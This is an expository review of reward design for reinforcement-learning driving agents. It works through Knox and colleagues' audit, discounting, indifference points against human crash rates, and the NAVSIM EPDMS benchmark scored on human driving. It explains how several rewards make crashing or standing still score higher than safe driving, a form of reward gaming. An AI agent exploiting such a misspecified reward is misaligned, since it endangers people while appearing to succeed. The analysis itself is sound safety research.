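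The five rewards in the table that have a collision penalty would need to make it between 66 and 575 times larger for the crash to score below the parked car. Chen's penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 661, and Toromanoff's from 1 to more than 575. Designers who had added up the reward for a whole drive would not have chosen penalties too small by this much. They seem more likely to have judged each reward on its own, as Booth and colleagues saw people do in Hungry Thirsty. Much of the reward that accumulates steadily during a drive is also reward shaping.

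Wang's reward fails for a different reason. A car gains points at a modest rate and needs nearly seven seconds to make up the crash penalty. But the audit's parked car misses its target speed by 16.67 m/s for the full six minutes allowed and loses about 6,000 points, while crashing at once would lose it only 50. Chen's reward has a milder form of the same fault. A parked car loses 50 points over the time limit, while one that somehow crashed and left its lane in the first instant would lose 11.

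Eight of the groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

### Whether later rewards are different

*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later CARLA paper that also has Chen as first author, uses a collision penalty of 200 instead of 10. The desired speed is also higher, at 8 m/s, and a car driving straight at that speed earns 7.9 points a step, or more than 200 after 26 steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car that drives for 2.6 seconds, covers 21 metres and then crashes still scores higher than one that never moves. The larger penalty was an improvement, but to judge whether it was large enough, the designers would have needed to compare it with the reward from a typical drive.

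The basic design remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most frequent reward terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance and speed at each step and subtracts a single penalty for a crash. Whether a reward of this form passes the test depends on its weights and on how long the drives are.

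*CORAL* (2026), a system that steers by laser sensor, also gives −10 to a car that runs out of time and −60 to one that crashes. If a parked car eventually times out, a crashing car scores higher only when its other rewards exceed the parked car's by more than 50 points. *CORAL* includes terms for idling, so a tester would have to compute the full reward for both trajectories to see which scores higher.

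### All nine rewards put the completed drive first

Knox and colleagues found that, under the audit's assumptions, all nine rewards gave the highest return to the drive that reached its destination. Seven rewards failed the audit only because they gave a higher return to crashing halfway than to not setting out.

The completed drive has the higher return because a crash ends the run. In the CARLA example, the crashing car loses almost nothing for the damage but misses the 500 points it would have earned on the second half of the route. Most of the deterrence that a collision penalty is supposed to provide comes from this lost reward, which works well as long as there is reward left to earn.

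Suppose the CARLA car is travelling at 60 km/h and something blocks the road 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes evenly for three seconds, it stops after 25 metres. It earns 25 points for distance and loses 3 for speed, a total of 22. If it drives into the obstacle, it earns 30 points for distance, then loses the same 3 for speed and perhaps half a point for damage, a total of about 26.5. Braking earns more only if the road clears and the car can drive on. If the road stays blocked, the collision earns about 4.5 points more than braking.

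The completed drive never occurred in training with Toromanoff's reward, because the car had no destination. It followed a generated route until something went wrong, so every run ended in failure and the comparison during learning was between failing sooner and failing later. The audit added a destination because testing had one.

A reversed pair also does not explain how a trained car drove. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reinforcement-learning car hit another car about every 0.58 km under training conditions, and a static object about every 0.42 km. Their imitation-learning car went 3.26 km and 5.38 km between such collisions. The reward's small penalty for crashing may have contributed to the difference, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues name other likely causes, such as the difficulty of tuning the learning algorithm in a slow simulator, and nobody retrained the car with a larger penalty to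 separate them. Poor learning must account for at least part of the crash rate, because a car that finished its routes would have scored far better on this reward than one that crashed every half-kilometre.

The trajectories are also idealised. The crashing car drives faultlessly until impact, at a constant speed in the middle of its lane. A person covering the same kilometre would slow for junctions, wait at lights and drift a little. The audit provides no evidence on how the nine rewards would rank real human drives.

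### How much depends on the assumed route and speed

This result depends on its assumptions, and the 1 km route is an obvious one to question. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' routes in the training town averaged 200, 400 and 770 metres, depending on the task. Crashes halfway along those would return about 101, 201 and 386. The crash's lead over the parked car is smaller on shorter routes, but it stays well above zero.

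With the audit's other assumptions held fixed, a car must travel 31 metres under the *CIRL* reward for a crash to earn a higher return than staying parked. This is the longest distance of the seven. The distance is 22 metres for Toromanoff's reward and 7 metres for Min's. For the CARLA reward, it is about 2 metres if the car gets no credit for speed, and zero if it does. Under the other three rewards, a crash earns more after any distance. Any plausible route is longer than 31 metres, so a crash earns more than staying parked under all seven rewards.

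Speed matters even less in several cases, because it cancels out over a given distance. Under *CIRL*'s reward, a car going half as fast gets half as many points per step but takes twice as many steps to cover the same ground, so it gets 36 points per metre at any speed where the reward is proportional to speed. Speed also cancels out in Jaritz's reward and, apart from a small time penalty, in Chen's up to 5 m/s. The CARLA reward gives points per metre directly.

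Min's reward is more sensitive to speed, since it gives no speed reward at 40 km/h, the minimum the task allows. A car that stayed at that speed without overtaking would have no reward to offset the crash penalty of 10, so the crash would rank below staying at home. Above about 40.3 km/h, the crash ranks higher again. The unknown step length matters little. Even with a full second per step, instead of the thirtieth of a second that Knox and colleagues assumed, a crash halfway at 80 km/h would return about 15.

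One assumption does change a result. Knox and colleagues fix the target speed in Wang's reward at 60 km/h, even for the parked car. In Wang's system, though, the learner sets the target, using actions that raise or lower it by a fixed percentage. A car that lowered its target to nearly zero and then stood still would avoid almost all of the 6,000-point penalty and keep collecting the reward for staying clear of other vehicles, for a return of about +2,290. That is higher than the return for the crash, so the reward would pass the test. But it is also higher than the 549.6 for the completed drive, which would be a worse problem than the one the audit reports. It is unclear whether the motion planner would let a car sit still like this.

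The racing game also deserves an exception. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it, and staying on the starting line to avoid a virtual crash would defeat the purpose of the game. Without Jaritz's reward, six of the remaining eight rewards fail. If Wang's is also excluded, five of seven fail, which is still most of them.

### What discounting does to the test

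All the returns so far weight every step equally, but most of the learners gave later steps less weight. According to Knox and colleagues, the first author of the CARLA paper believes that its discount factor was 0.99, a typical value for the learning algorithm it used. Although 0.99 is close to 1, the discount compounds quickly because it applies at every step, and there are ten steps a second.

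At 60 km/h the car covers 1.67 metres in each step and earns 1.67 points for it. Leaving aside the small terms for speed and lane, the discounted return after N steps is

G = 1.67 × (1 − 0.99^N) / (1 − 0.99)

The crash comes after 300 steps and the completed drive takes 600. The formula gives about 158 for the crash and about 166 for the completed drive, against 0 for the parked car. The order is the same as before, but the crash now loses about 5% of the completed drive's return, compared with half without discounting, because rewards after the first half-minute count for so little.

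Discounting also shrinks the collision penalty. A penalty at step 300 has a weight of 0.99^299, or about 0.05. Without discounting, a penalty just over 501 would rank the crash below the parked car. With discounting, the penalty has to be about 3,200, because only a twentieth of it counts against 158 points of discounted income, most of which arrived early. A designer who added up the undiscounted rewards and raised the penalty to 600 would still be training on a reward that ranks the crash higher.

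The required penalty also depends on where the crash happens, much more steeply than before.

| Crash after | Steps at 60 km/h | Penalty needed, no discounting | Penalty needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 100 | 137 |
| 500 m | 300 | 500 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 m | 600 | 1,000 | 68,000 |

Speed hardly mattered before, but now it matters a great deal. At 30 km/h the car takes 600 steps to reach the halfway point, so discounting shrinks the penalty further, and the penalty needed for a crash at 500 metres rises from 3,200 to about 34,000. If anything, a slower car should need a smaller penalty.

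*CIRL* is an extreme case because it used a discount factor of 0.9. Measured from the start of the route, a crash 30 seconds away has a weight of about 2 in 100 trillion. The crashed and completed drives both return 600 points and differ only past the tenth decimal place. Raising the collision penalty from 100 to a million would not visibly change that comparison.

*CIRL*'s car still had a reason to avoid a crash. A learner chooses an action at every step and discounts from its current position, so a collision two steps away keeps most of its weight. Discounting mainly shrinks the crash penalty while the car is still parked and, in effect, deciding whether to set out. A penalty large enough to influence that decision will have an enormous discounted value when the car is about to hit something.

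Knox and colleagues reasonably leave out discounting, because they see the discount factor as an aid to the learner rather than part of what people want, and a crash is no less bad for happening later in the trip. But the learner maximises the discounted sum, so it is worth computing both sums, which takes almost no extra work. If the undiscounted sum ranks the pair wrongly, the designer has specified the wrong task. The task may be fine if only the discounted sum ranks them wrongly, but the learner is then working on a different one.

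With discounting, it also helps to start some pairs a second or two before the collision, with the car already moving, and to compare hitting the obstacle with braking in time. Discounting barely reduces the crash penalty over such a short time, so the two returns depend much more on how the reward values the crash.

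## Checking how much risk the reward accepts

Two of the nine driving rewards correctly rank a crash below staying parked. But any trip has some chance of ending in a crash, and the reward also determines how large a chance is worth taking. A reward can correctly rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, and still favour driving when most trips end in a crash.

For example, in the three-step drive with a crash penalty of 3 and no discounting, arriving returns 3, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −1, so the outcomes are ranked correctly. But a car that arrives on one trip in three and crashes on the other two has an average return of (3 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

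### The indifference point

Knox and colleagues check for this by calculating an *indifference point*, the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked only if the car's chance of arriving is above p. For the three-step drive, 0 = 3p − (1 − p), so p = 0.25. This reward therefore makes a crash on up to three trips in four acceptable.

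To solve the equation in general, split G(parked) into p × G(parked) + (1 − p) × G(parked) and collect the terms:

(1 − p) × (G(parked) − G(crash)) = p × (G(success) − G(parked))

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

The numerator of the last fraction is how much lower the return is for a crash than for staying parked, and the denominator is how much higher the return is for arriving than for staying parked. The fraction is therefore the number of successful trips that make up for one crash. Unlike the difference between two returns, it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so a tester can compare p across different reward functions.

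For the seven rewards that rank the crash above the parked car, the numerator is negative, so no probability solves the equation. Those rewards favour driving even when a crash is certain.

People have indifference points too, so the reward's can be checked against theirs. Knox and colleagues note that human drivers sometimes refuse to set out in severe weather. The method also works outside driving, as long as the system can choose between a default with a guaranteed result and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. Their other example is a video game in which the player can finish the level now or try for more points and risk running out of time.

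A probability per trip is hard to compare with accident statistics, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

A higher number means a stricter reward.

### The two rewards that passed

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections. Their reward is −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A completed crossing therefore returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves gets a return of −1, because it loses 0.01 at each of the 100 steps before a 20-second time limit.

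The other reward comes from *LeTS-Drive* (2019), in which Cai and colleagues trained a car to drive through crowds. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each tenth of a second and 0.1 whenever the car speeds up or slows down. A collision subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Knox and colleagues assume a 40-metre route and take the other figures from the best system in *LeTS-Drive*, which took 29.6 seconds on average.

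| | Intersection | *LeTS-Drive* |
|---|---|---|
| G(crash) | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| G(parked) | −1 | −120 |
| G(success) | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Successful trips per crash, p/(1 − p) | 5.06 | 25.1 |
| Indifference point p | 0.835 | 0.962 |
| km per collision | 0.11 | 1.02 |

So the intersection reward favours driving if the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, and the *LeTS-Drive* reward favours it if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 26.

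(For *LeTS-Drive*, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which is what the formula gives at a speed of zero. At the 1.35 m/s they assume, it gives about −2,342. Their p of 0.962 follows from the second number, so only the printed return is wrong.)

By Knox and colleagues' count, these two rewards are the only ones without reward shaping in the ten papers they studied closely, so all seven that failed used it. Neither of the two gives the car anything for moving, so a car that crashes halfway has earned nothing to offset the penalty. Nine rewards are too few to prove a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

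The results depend on the penalty for staying parked. In Isele's harder scenarios, where something blocks the car's view of the traffic, the time limit is 60 seconds instead of 20. The parked car then returns −3, and if the other two returns stay the same, the reward accepts a crash every 0.05 km. For *LeTS-Drive*, doubling the limit to four minutes would cut the distance per accepted crash from 1.02 km to 0.42 km. If a car that stays at home received no time penalty, *LeTS-Drive*'s reward would never favour driving, because even a successful trip returns −31.4. A tester therefore has to decide what "not driving" means before computing p.

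Discounting matters less here than for the long routes because a crossing is short. With Isele's discount factor of 0.99, the intersection reward accepts a crash about every 0.14 km, compared with 0.11 km without discounting.

*LeTS-Drive*'s result also depends on speed, because the penalty grows with the square of the speed and 1.35 m/s is a walking pace. If the car hit something at 30 km/h, with all else equal, the figure would be about 32 km per collision.

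A lenient indifference point still matters once the car drives well and has no reason to stay parked, because the same numbers determine how it trades safety against time. Under the intersection reward, waiting one more second lowers the score by 0.05 points, and crashing instead of arriving lowers it by 10.9. The car therefore scores higher on average by going a second sooner, unless that adds more than about 1 in 220 to its chance of a crash. Under *LeTS-Drive*'s reward, the limit is an added risk of about 1 in 2,300 for each second saved. Collisions in *LeTS-Drive* include hitting pedestrians, though only at walking pace.

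### Human drivers as the standard

Knox and colleagues compare the rewards with American drivers aged 50 to 60, those aged 16 and 17, and 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit. They use the two teenage groups as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, because the law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers.

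Knox and colleagues take their figures for sober drivers from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which counts police-reported crashes in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 were in 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties were in 315, or one every 511,000 km. Drivers in their sixties had the lowest rate, with 241 crashes, or one every 668,000 km, although Knox and colleagues describe drivers in their fifties as the safest group.

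For the drunk teenager, they multiply the sober rate by 37, an estimate from a 2007 study of drivers' blood alcohol. That gives a crash roughly every 3,000 km. A later paper from the same research, *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk*, cautions that under-21s who drink and drive are probably risk-takers to begin with, so the multiplier shouldn't be read as the effect of alcohol alone. Knox and colleagues write that *LeTS-Drive*'s reward would approve a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as this teenager. Their own inputs give nearly 3,000 times. (Dividing miles by kilometres gives about 1,850, which may explain the difference.)

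Intersections are more dangerous than open road, so crashes per crossing are a fairer measure for the intersection reward than distance per collision. The reward still accepts far more risk than a human driver takes by this measure. Even if all of a sober 16-year-old's crashes happened at intersections, and the driver met only one intersection per kilometre, the driver would crash once in 112,000 crossings, while the reward accepts one crash in six.

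Police figures also leave out many minor crashes, while a reward usually penalises any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. Including unreported crashes might halve the distance people drive between crashes, but it would still be thousands of times longer than the distances the two rewards accept.

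Driverless taxis have led to better benchmarks, because judging them requires a human crash rate for the same streets. Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

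Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Human drivers | Crashes per million miles | km per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17, drunk (estimate) | 530 | 3,000 |
| Aged 16–17 | 14.3 | 112,000 |
| Aged 60–69 | 2.4 | 668,000 |
| Waymo's cities, reported to police | 4.06 | 396,000 |
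| Waymo's cities, any injury | 3.77 | 427,000 |
| Waymo's cities, any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1,000,000 |
| Waymo's cities, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 7,700,000 |

The injury rate is nearly as high as the rate for all police-reported crashes, partly because Waymo raises it to account for unreported injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, or one every 2.4 million km.

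The human rate for the same kind of crash also varies a lot by place. Waymo's human benchmark for injuries is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A reward that only matched human drivers in San Francisco would be too lenient for Phoenix, because it would accept more than three times the human injury rate there.

People disagree about whether an average human is the right standard. Streetsblog (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the institute's study. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the human record. The dispute hardly matters for the two rewards, because both fall far short of every standard in the table.

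Both rewards are so lenient that, under the audit's assumptions, they would favour driving over staying parked even at the crash rate measured for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed the system in simulation and on a test track in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, or once every 535 km, which they put at roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

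### How large the penalty would have to be

A designer can also run the calculation backwards, by choosing an acceptable distance per collision, D, and solving for the crash return. With a route of length L,

G(crash) = G(parked) − (D/L − 0.5) × (G(success) − G(parked))

If D is 100,000 km, which is slightly more lenient than the record of sober 16- and 17-year-olds, then D/L for the intersection reward is 100,000/0.02, or 5 million crossings. Each successful crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the crash return has to be about −9 million. This means raising the penalty from 10 to about 9 million.

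| Reward | Route | Current crash penalty | Penalty for 100,000 km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.02 km | 10 | 9 million |
| *LeTS-Drive*, at 1.35 m/s | 0.04 km | 2,326 | 221 million |
| CARLA | 1 km | 0.00002 | 100 million |

The CARLA reward is one of the seven that failed. A penalty of just over 501 would correct its ranking, but the penalty would have to be 200,000 times larger to require driving as safe as a teenager's.

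These penalties look absurd mainly because the trips are so short. Suppose a 10 km taxi ride is worth $10 more than no ride. At 100,000 km per collision, there are 10,000 rides for each crash, so the crash penalty should be about $100,000, which few people would call extreme. The intersection reward needs a penalty of millions of points because each 20-metre crossing is worth 1.8 points and, at the same collision rate, there are 5 million crossings for each crash.

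It would also be better for the penalty to depend on the severity of the collision. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. A single penalty would be far too harsh for those crashes if it were calibrated on serious injuries, and too lenient for the rest if it were calibrated on dents. *LeTS-Drive*'s penalty at least grows with speed. If a reward separates crashes by severity, a tester can compute an indifference point for each level and compare it with the human rate for crashes of that severity.

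### The objection that a large penalty teaches the car to stay parked

Training begins with a car that can barely drive. If the crash penalty is 9 million, even a car that succeeds on 9,999 crossings out of 10,000 has an expected return of about −899, compared with −1 for staying parked. The learning algorithm will probably settle on not moving, and the car then won't get the practice it needs to improve. On this view, a lenient penalty is a sensible way to get the car to practise.

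Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and describe it as the algorithm correctly learning that its driving isn't yet safe enough. On a public road, staying parked would be the right decision for such a driver. It is a problem here only because the car is in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

They reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or treat leniency as temporary reward shaping, with a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the car improves. By the end of training the car is learning from the reward the designer meant, so the early leniency doesn't change which behaviour is best. They add that any fixed, lenient penalty suits only one level of skill, because a penalty that restrains an unskilled car without stopping it from driving will be too weak once the car drives well. This seems right, because the penalty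 is supposed to reflect how bad a crash is, which doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

Knox and colleagues left testing the reply to future work. Later experiments support parts of it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) trained simulated robots on the task alone first, then added the constraints. Where the constraints interfered with the task, robots trained on the full reward from the start got stuck satisfying the constraints and never learned the task, the same failure as staying parked. The two-stage method avoided this, and its advantage grew as the constraints carried more weight. The researchers also tried resetting either the trained network or the stored experience between stages. The network mattered more, which supports the idea of a better starting policy.

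*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) found a similar advantage on several robotics benchmarks, but its added terms cover things like jerky movement, and a penalty for jerkiness is much milder than one for a crash.

In driving, *CORAL* changes its reward weights in five stages while the routes get longer. The full system reached the goal in all 20 of its test episodes on the longest routes during training. With both the reward and route schedules switched off, success fell to 55%. But the crash penalty stays at −60 throughout, and the simulated town has no other traffic, so these results support scheduling in general, not a rising crash penalty.

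The closest match to the proposal is a system for rough terrain. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) start with smaller penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raise them steadily over the first 2% of training so that the car doesn't settle on standing still. They also train without discounting. Two real vehicles then drove a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. The car learned to move, but Steinecker and colleagues didn't train a version without the gradual increase, so we don't know how much it contributed. The test drives were also too short to show whether a car crashes less than once in 100,000 km.

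To encourage early driving, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) recommends having agents explore more so that they receive enough positive reward alongside the penalties, especially early on. Some designers still use small penalties. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) give a car 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and subtract at most 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s, so reaching nine waypoints outweighs the crash.

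None of these experiments trains a car under a crash penalty that requires human-level safety, and a schedule alone may not be enough to make such training work. With the full penalty of 9 million, the intersection reward favours driving only if the car crashes less than once in about 5 million crossings. *MILER*'s whole training run had a little over 2 million episodes. A car that safe would probably not crash once in that many episodes, so the algorithm would have almost no crashes to learn from.

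## Scoring recorded human driving with current driving benchmarks

Knox and colleagues' audit used only hypothetical drives. A more direct check is to run the score on recordings of trained drivers and examine every point they lose. A lost point may come from a driver's mistake, a rule that doesn't suit the situation, or a wrong label, and only someone who looks at the scene can tell which.

NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded city driving by trained operators, is well suited to scoring human driving. In each scene, a system plans the next four seconds of driving, a simulator carries out the plan, and a set of rules scores the result from 0 to 1. To score the human driver, a tester enters the trajectory the human drove as the plan. The original score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), and the newer one is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Developers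 also train systems on both scores, which causes other problems.

### How PDMS and EPDMS combine their terms

Both scores multiply the safety terms and average the quality terms. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the PDMS formula as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

and Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the extended version as

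EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 1 for no collision, 0.5 for hitting a static object, 0 for other at-fault collisions |
| DAC, drivable area | 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface, otherwise 0 |
| DDC, driving direction | 1 if the car covers less than 2 m against the traffic in any one second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 m, otherwise 0 |
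| TLC, traffic lights | 0 if any corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light, otherwise 1 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance covered, as a share of what a reference planner covers |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if the predicted time to contact falls below a safety margin, otherwise 1 |
| LK, lane keeping | 0 if the car stays off the lane centre for too long, otherwise 1 |
| C, HC and EC, comfort | 1 if the motion is smooth; HC includes the 1.5 seconds before the plan starts, and EC compares successive plans |

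Human drivers lose most of their quality points on progress and lane keeping, so the exact definitions of those two terms matter. Progress is

EP = min(1, d_ego / d_ref)

where d_ego is how far the car advances along its route and d_ref is how far a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed would safely get. If d_ref is under 5 metres, the benchmark discards the ratio because it becomes unstable. Lane keeping fails if the centre of the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of the nearest lane for more than 2 seconds without a break. Intersections don't count.

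EPDMS multiplies its safety terms, which avoids the main fault in the seven driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car. An at-fault crash into another car scores 0, however much progress came before it. A car that stands still and breaks no rule loses only the points for progress, so it scores 11/16, or about 0.69, and a perfect drive scores 1. The order is right, but the accepted risk is still high, because driving has a higher expected score than standing still unless the chance of a crash within those four seconds is more than about 31%.

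### What trained drivers score

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the human trajectories in NAVSIM's navtrain training set and navtest test set. The last column of the table shows how much each term lowers the navtest total, estimated by applying the weights to the average scores.

| Term | navtrain | navtest | Points lost on navtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, drivable area, direction, time to collision | 1.00 each | 1.00 each | about 0 |
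| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.028 |
| Progress | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.041 |
| Lane keeping | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| History comfort | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| Extended comfort | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.013 |
| **EPDMS** | **0.92** | **0.90** | |

Human drivers lose the most points on progress, partly because it has a weight of 5. Song and colleagues concentrate on progress and lane keeping and treat the safety terms as close to perfect. But on navtest, drivers lose more points on traffic lights than on lane keeping, even though they fail the traffic light rule much less often, because one failure reduces the whole scene's score to 0.

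The near-perfect scores for collisions and staying on the road partly result from how NAVSIM chose its scenes. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NAVSIM's documented procedure removes scenes in which the human's PDMS is below 0.8. This should exclude any scene in which the driver hits another car or leaves the road, since the PDMS is then 0, and any scene in which the driver is perfect on everything else but has a progress score below 0.52. Guo and colleagues still found at least 34 scenes below the threshold among the 103,288 in navtrain, but the screening clearly favours scenes in which the human does well.

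PDMS has no terms for lane keeping or traffic lights, so the screening didn't remove scenes where drivers broke those rules. The human averages for those two terms therefore come from a fairer sample. Guo and colleagues counted 9,982 lane-keeping failures and 2,156 traffic-light failures by human drivers in navtrain, which match the averages in the table.

### Why careful drivers lose points

Some drivers leave the centre of the lane to pass a stopped vehicle or give someone more room. In one scene from Song and colleagues' dataset, a trajectory moves briefly left to keep a safe distance to the side. EPDMS scores it below an alternative that stays in the lane but makes less progress than it could.

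That explanation probably doesn't cover every failure. Guo and colleagues measured how far human drivers strayed from the lane centre in 9,831 navtrain scenes where they failed lane keeping. The largest deviation was at most 1 metre in 32% of the scenes and more than 3.5 metres in 9%. Going round a stopped vehicle usually takes more than a metre, so many of the smaller deviations may be ordinary drift, or the mapped lane centre may differ from where people normally drive.

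Progress is measured against PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that cannot respond to many of the visual cues that make people slow down, so drivers lose points for caution. But an average progress score of 0.87 is weak evidence of a problem. The score is capped at 1, so a driver who is sometimes slower than PDM-Closed and sometimes faster still averages below 1. PDM-Closed itself scores 100% for progress on NAVSIM's leaderboard, as expected.

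A human driver can fail the traffic-light rule because the data is wrong. Cao and colleagues describe a scene in which a truck blocked the view of a right-turn signal and the dataset recorded the light as red. The surrounding video frames showed it was green, so the driver had not run a red light. In another scene, a driver makes a tight but safe turn past a stationary car and fails the time-to-collision rule, which uses the same safety margin everywhere.

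Song and colleagues leave out extended comfort because comfort is subjective and hard to judge from images. That seems reasonable, though it leaves 0.013 of the lost points on navtest unexplained.

### How much progress makes up for leaving the lane

Lane keeping has a weight of 2 and progress has a weight of 5. If everything else is equal, a trajectory that fails lane keeping needs a progress score that is 0.4 (2/5) higher to match one that passes. If the reference planner covers 40 metres in the four seconds, that is a difference of 16 metres.

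Suppose a van has stopped in the road. One driver steers round it, fails lane keeping and gets 0.9 for progress. Another stays in the lane behind the van and gets 0.6. With every other term at 1, their scores are

Round the van: (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.844

Behind the van: (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.875

EPDMS scores waiting behind the van higher than going round it, although many people would go round. Going round would score higher if the waiting car's progress were below 0.5. EPDMS weighs progress against leaving the lane the same way whether the driver leaves it to avoid a van or because they are distracted by a phone.

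### DriveCritic: asking which trajectory is better

Deducting points from a human trajectory is a problem only if people would have preferred that trajectory. To find out, Song and colleagues paired human trajectories with alternatives from a fixed library and labelled 1,166 test pairs by preference.

In 663 pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In some of these, the human left the lane and scored at least 0.88 on progress, while the alternative stayed in the lane and scored at least 0.2 lower. Song and colleagues also included pairs with the roles reversed, so that a model couldn't do well by always choosing the trajectory that left the lane. The remaining 503 pairs differ only in progress, with the human scoring 0.75 or less and the alternative scoring at least 0.2 higher.

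| | Lane versus progress | Progress only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 663 | 503 | 1,166 |
| Annotator preferred the human | 91.7% | 60.4% | 78.2% |
| EPDMS agreed with the annotator | about 43% | about 40% | 41.4% |

(Song and colleagues report only the overall figure for EPDMS. The split follows from how they chose the pairs. In every progress-only pair, EPDMS favours the faster alternative, so it agrees with the annotator only on the 199 pairs in which the annotator did too.)

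The lane-versus-progress pairs are strong evidence against EPDMS, at least for scenes like these. The annotator nearly always preferred what the human did, but the EPDMS ranking matched that preference less than half the time. The progress-only pairs are more ambiguous because the annotator chose the faster alternative in about 40% of them, so some slow drivers deserved to lose points.

Song and colleagues then trained a model to judge the pairs. Its inputs are the view from three cameras, a map with both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the progress and lane-keeping scores. Its judgments matched the annotator's on 76% of the pairs, compared with 65% for a simpler trained classifier and 55% for GPT-5 without special training.

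The judge's 76% is much better than EPDMS's result, but it is less impressive than it looks because always choosing the human's trajectory would have given 78.2%. The judge couldn't follow that rule, since it doesn't know which trajectory is the human's, but the labels are clearly lopsided. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories, the judge gave the same verdict only 82% of the time.

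Song and colleagues picked scenes where they already suspected EPDMS of being wrong, and the progress-only pairs guarantee a disagreement whenever the annotator prefers the human's driving. The 41.4% for EPDMS therefore doesn't estimate how often the score is wrong in general, and a figure below 50% doesn't mean that it is worse than guessing on ordinary driving.

The labels also come from one person, the paper's main author, who has more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving. Song and colleagues discarded pairs that were too ambiguous, and they didn't measure agreement between raters. A second annotator would probably not change the conclusion for pairs with a preference as strong as 91.7%, but a more patient or more hurried annotator might change it for the progress-only pairs, where the split is about 60 to 40.

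### Excusing a rule that the human also broke

Cao and colleagues knew that good drivers sometimes break these rules, so they added an exception to EPDMS. For each term m, the score uses

filter(m) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(system) otherwise

If the human driver scored 0 on a rule in that scene, every system gets full marks for that rule. This prevents a system from losing points because of a mislabelled traffic light or for briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

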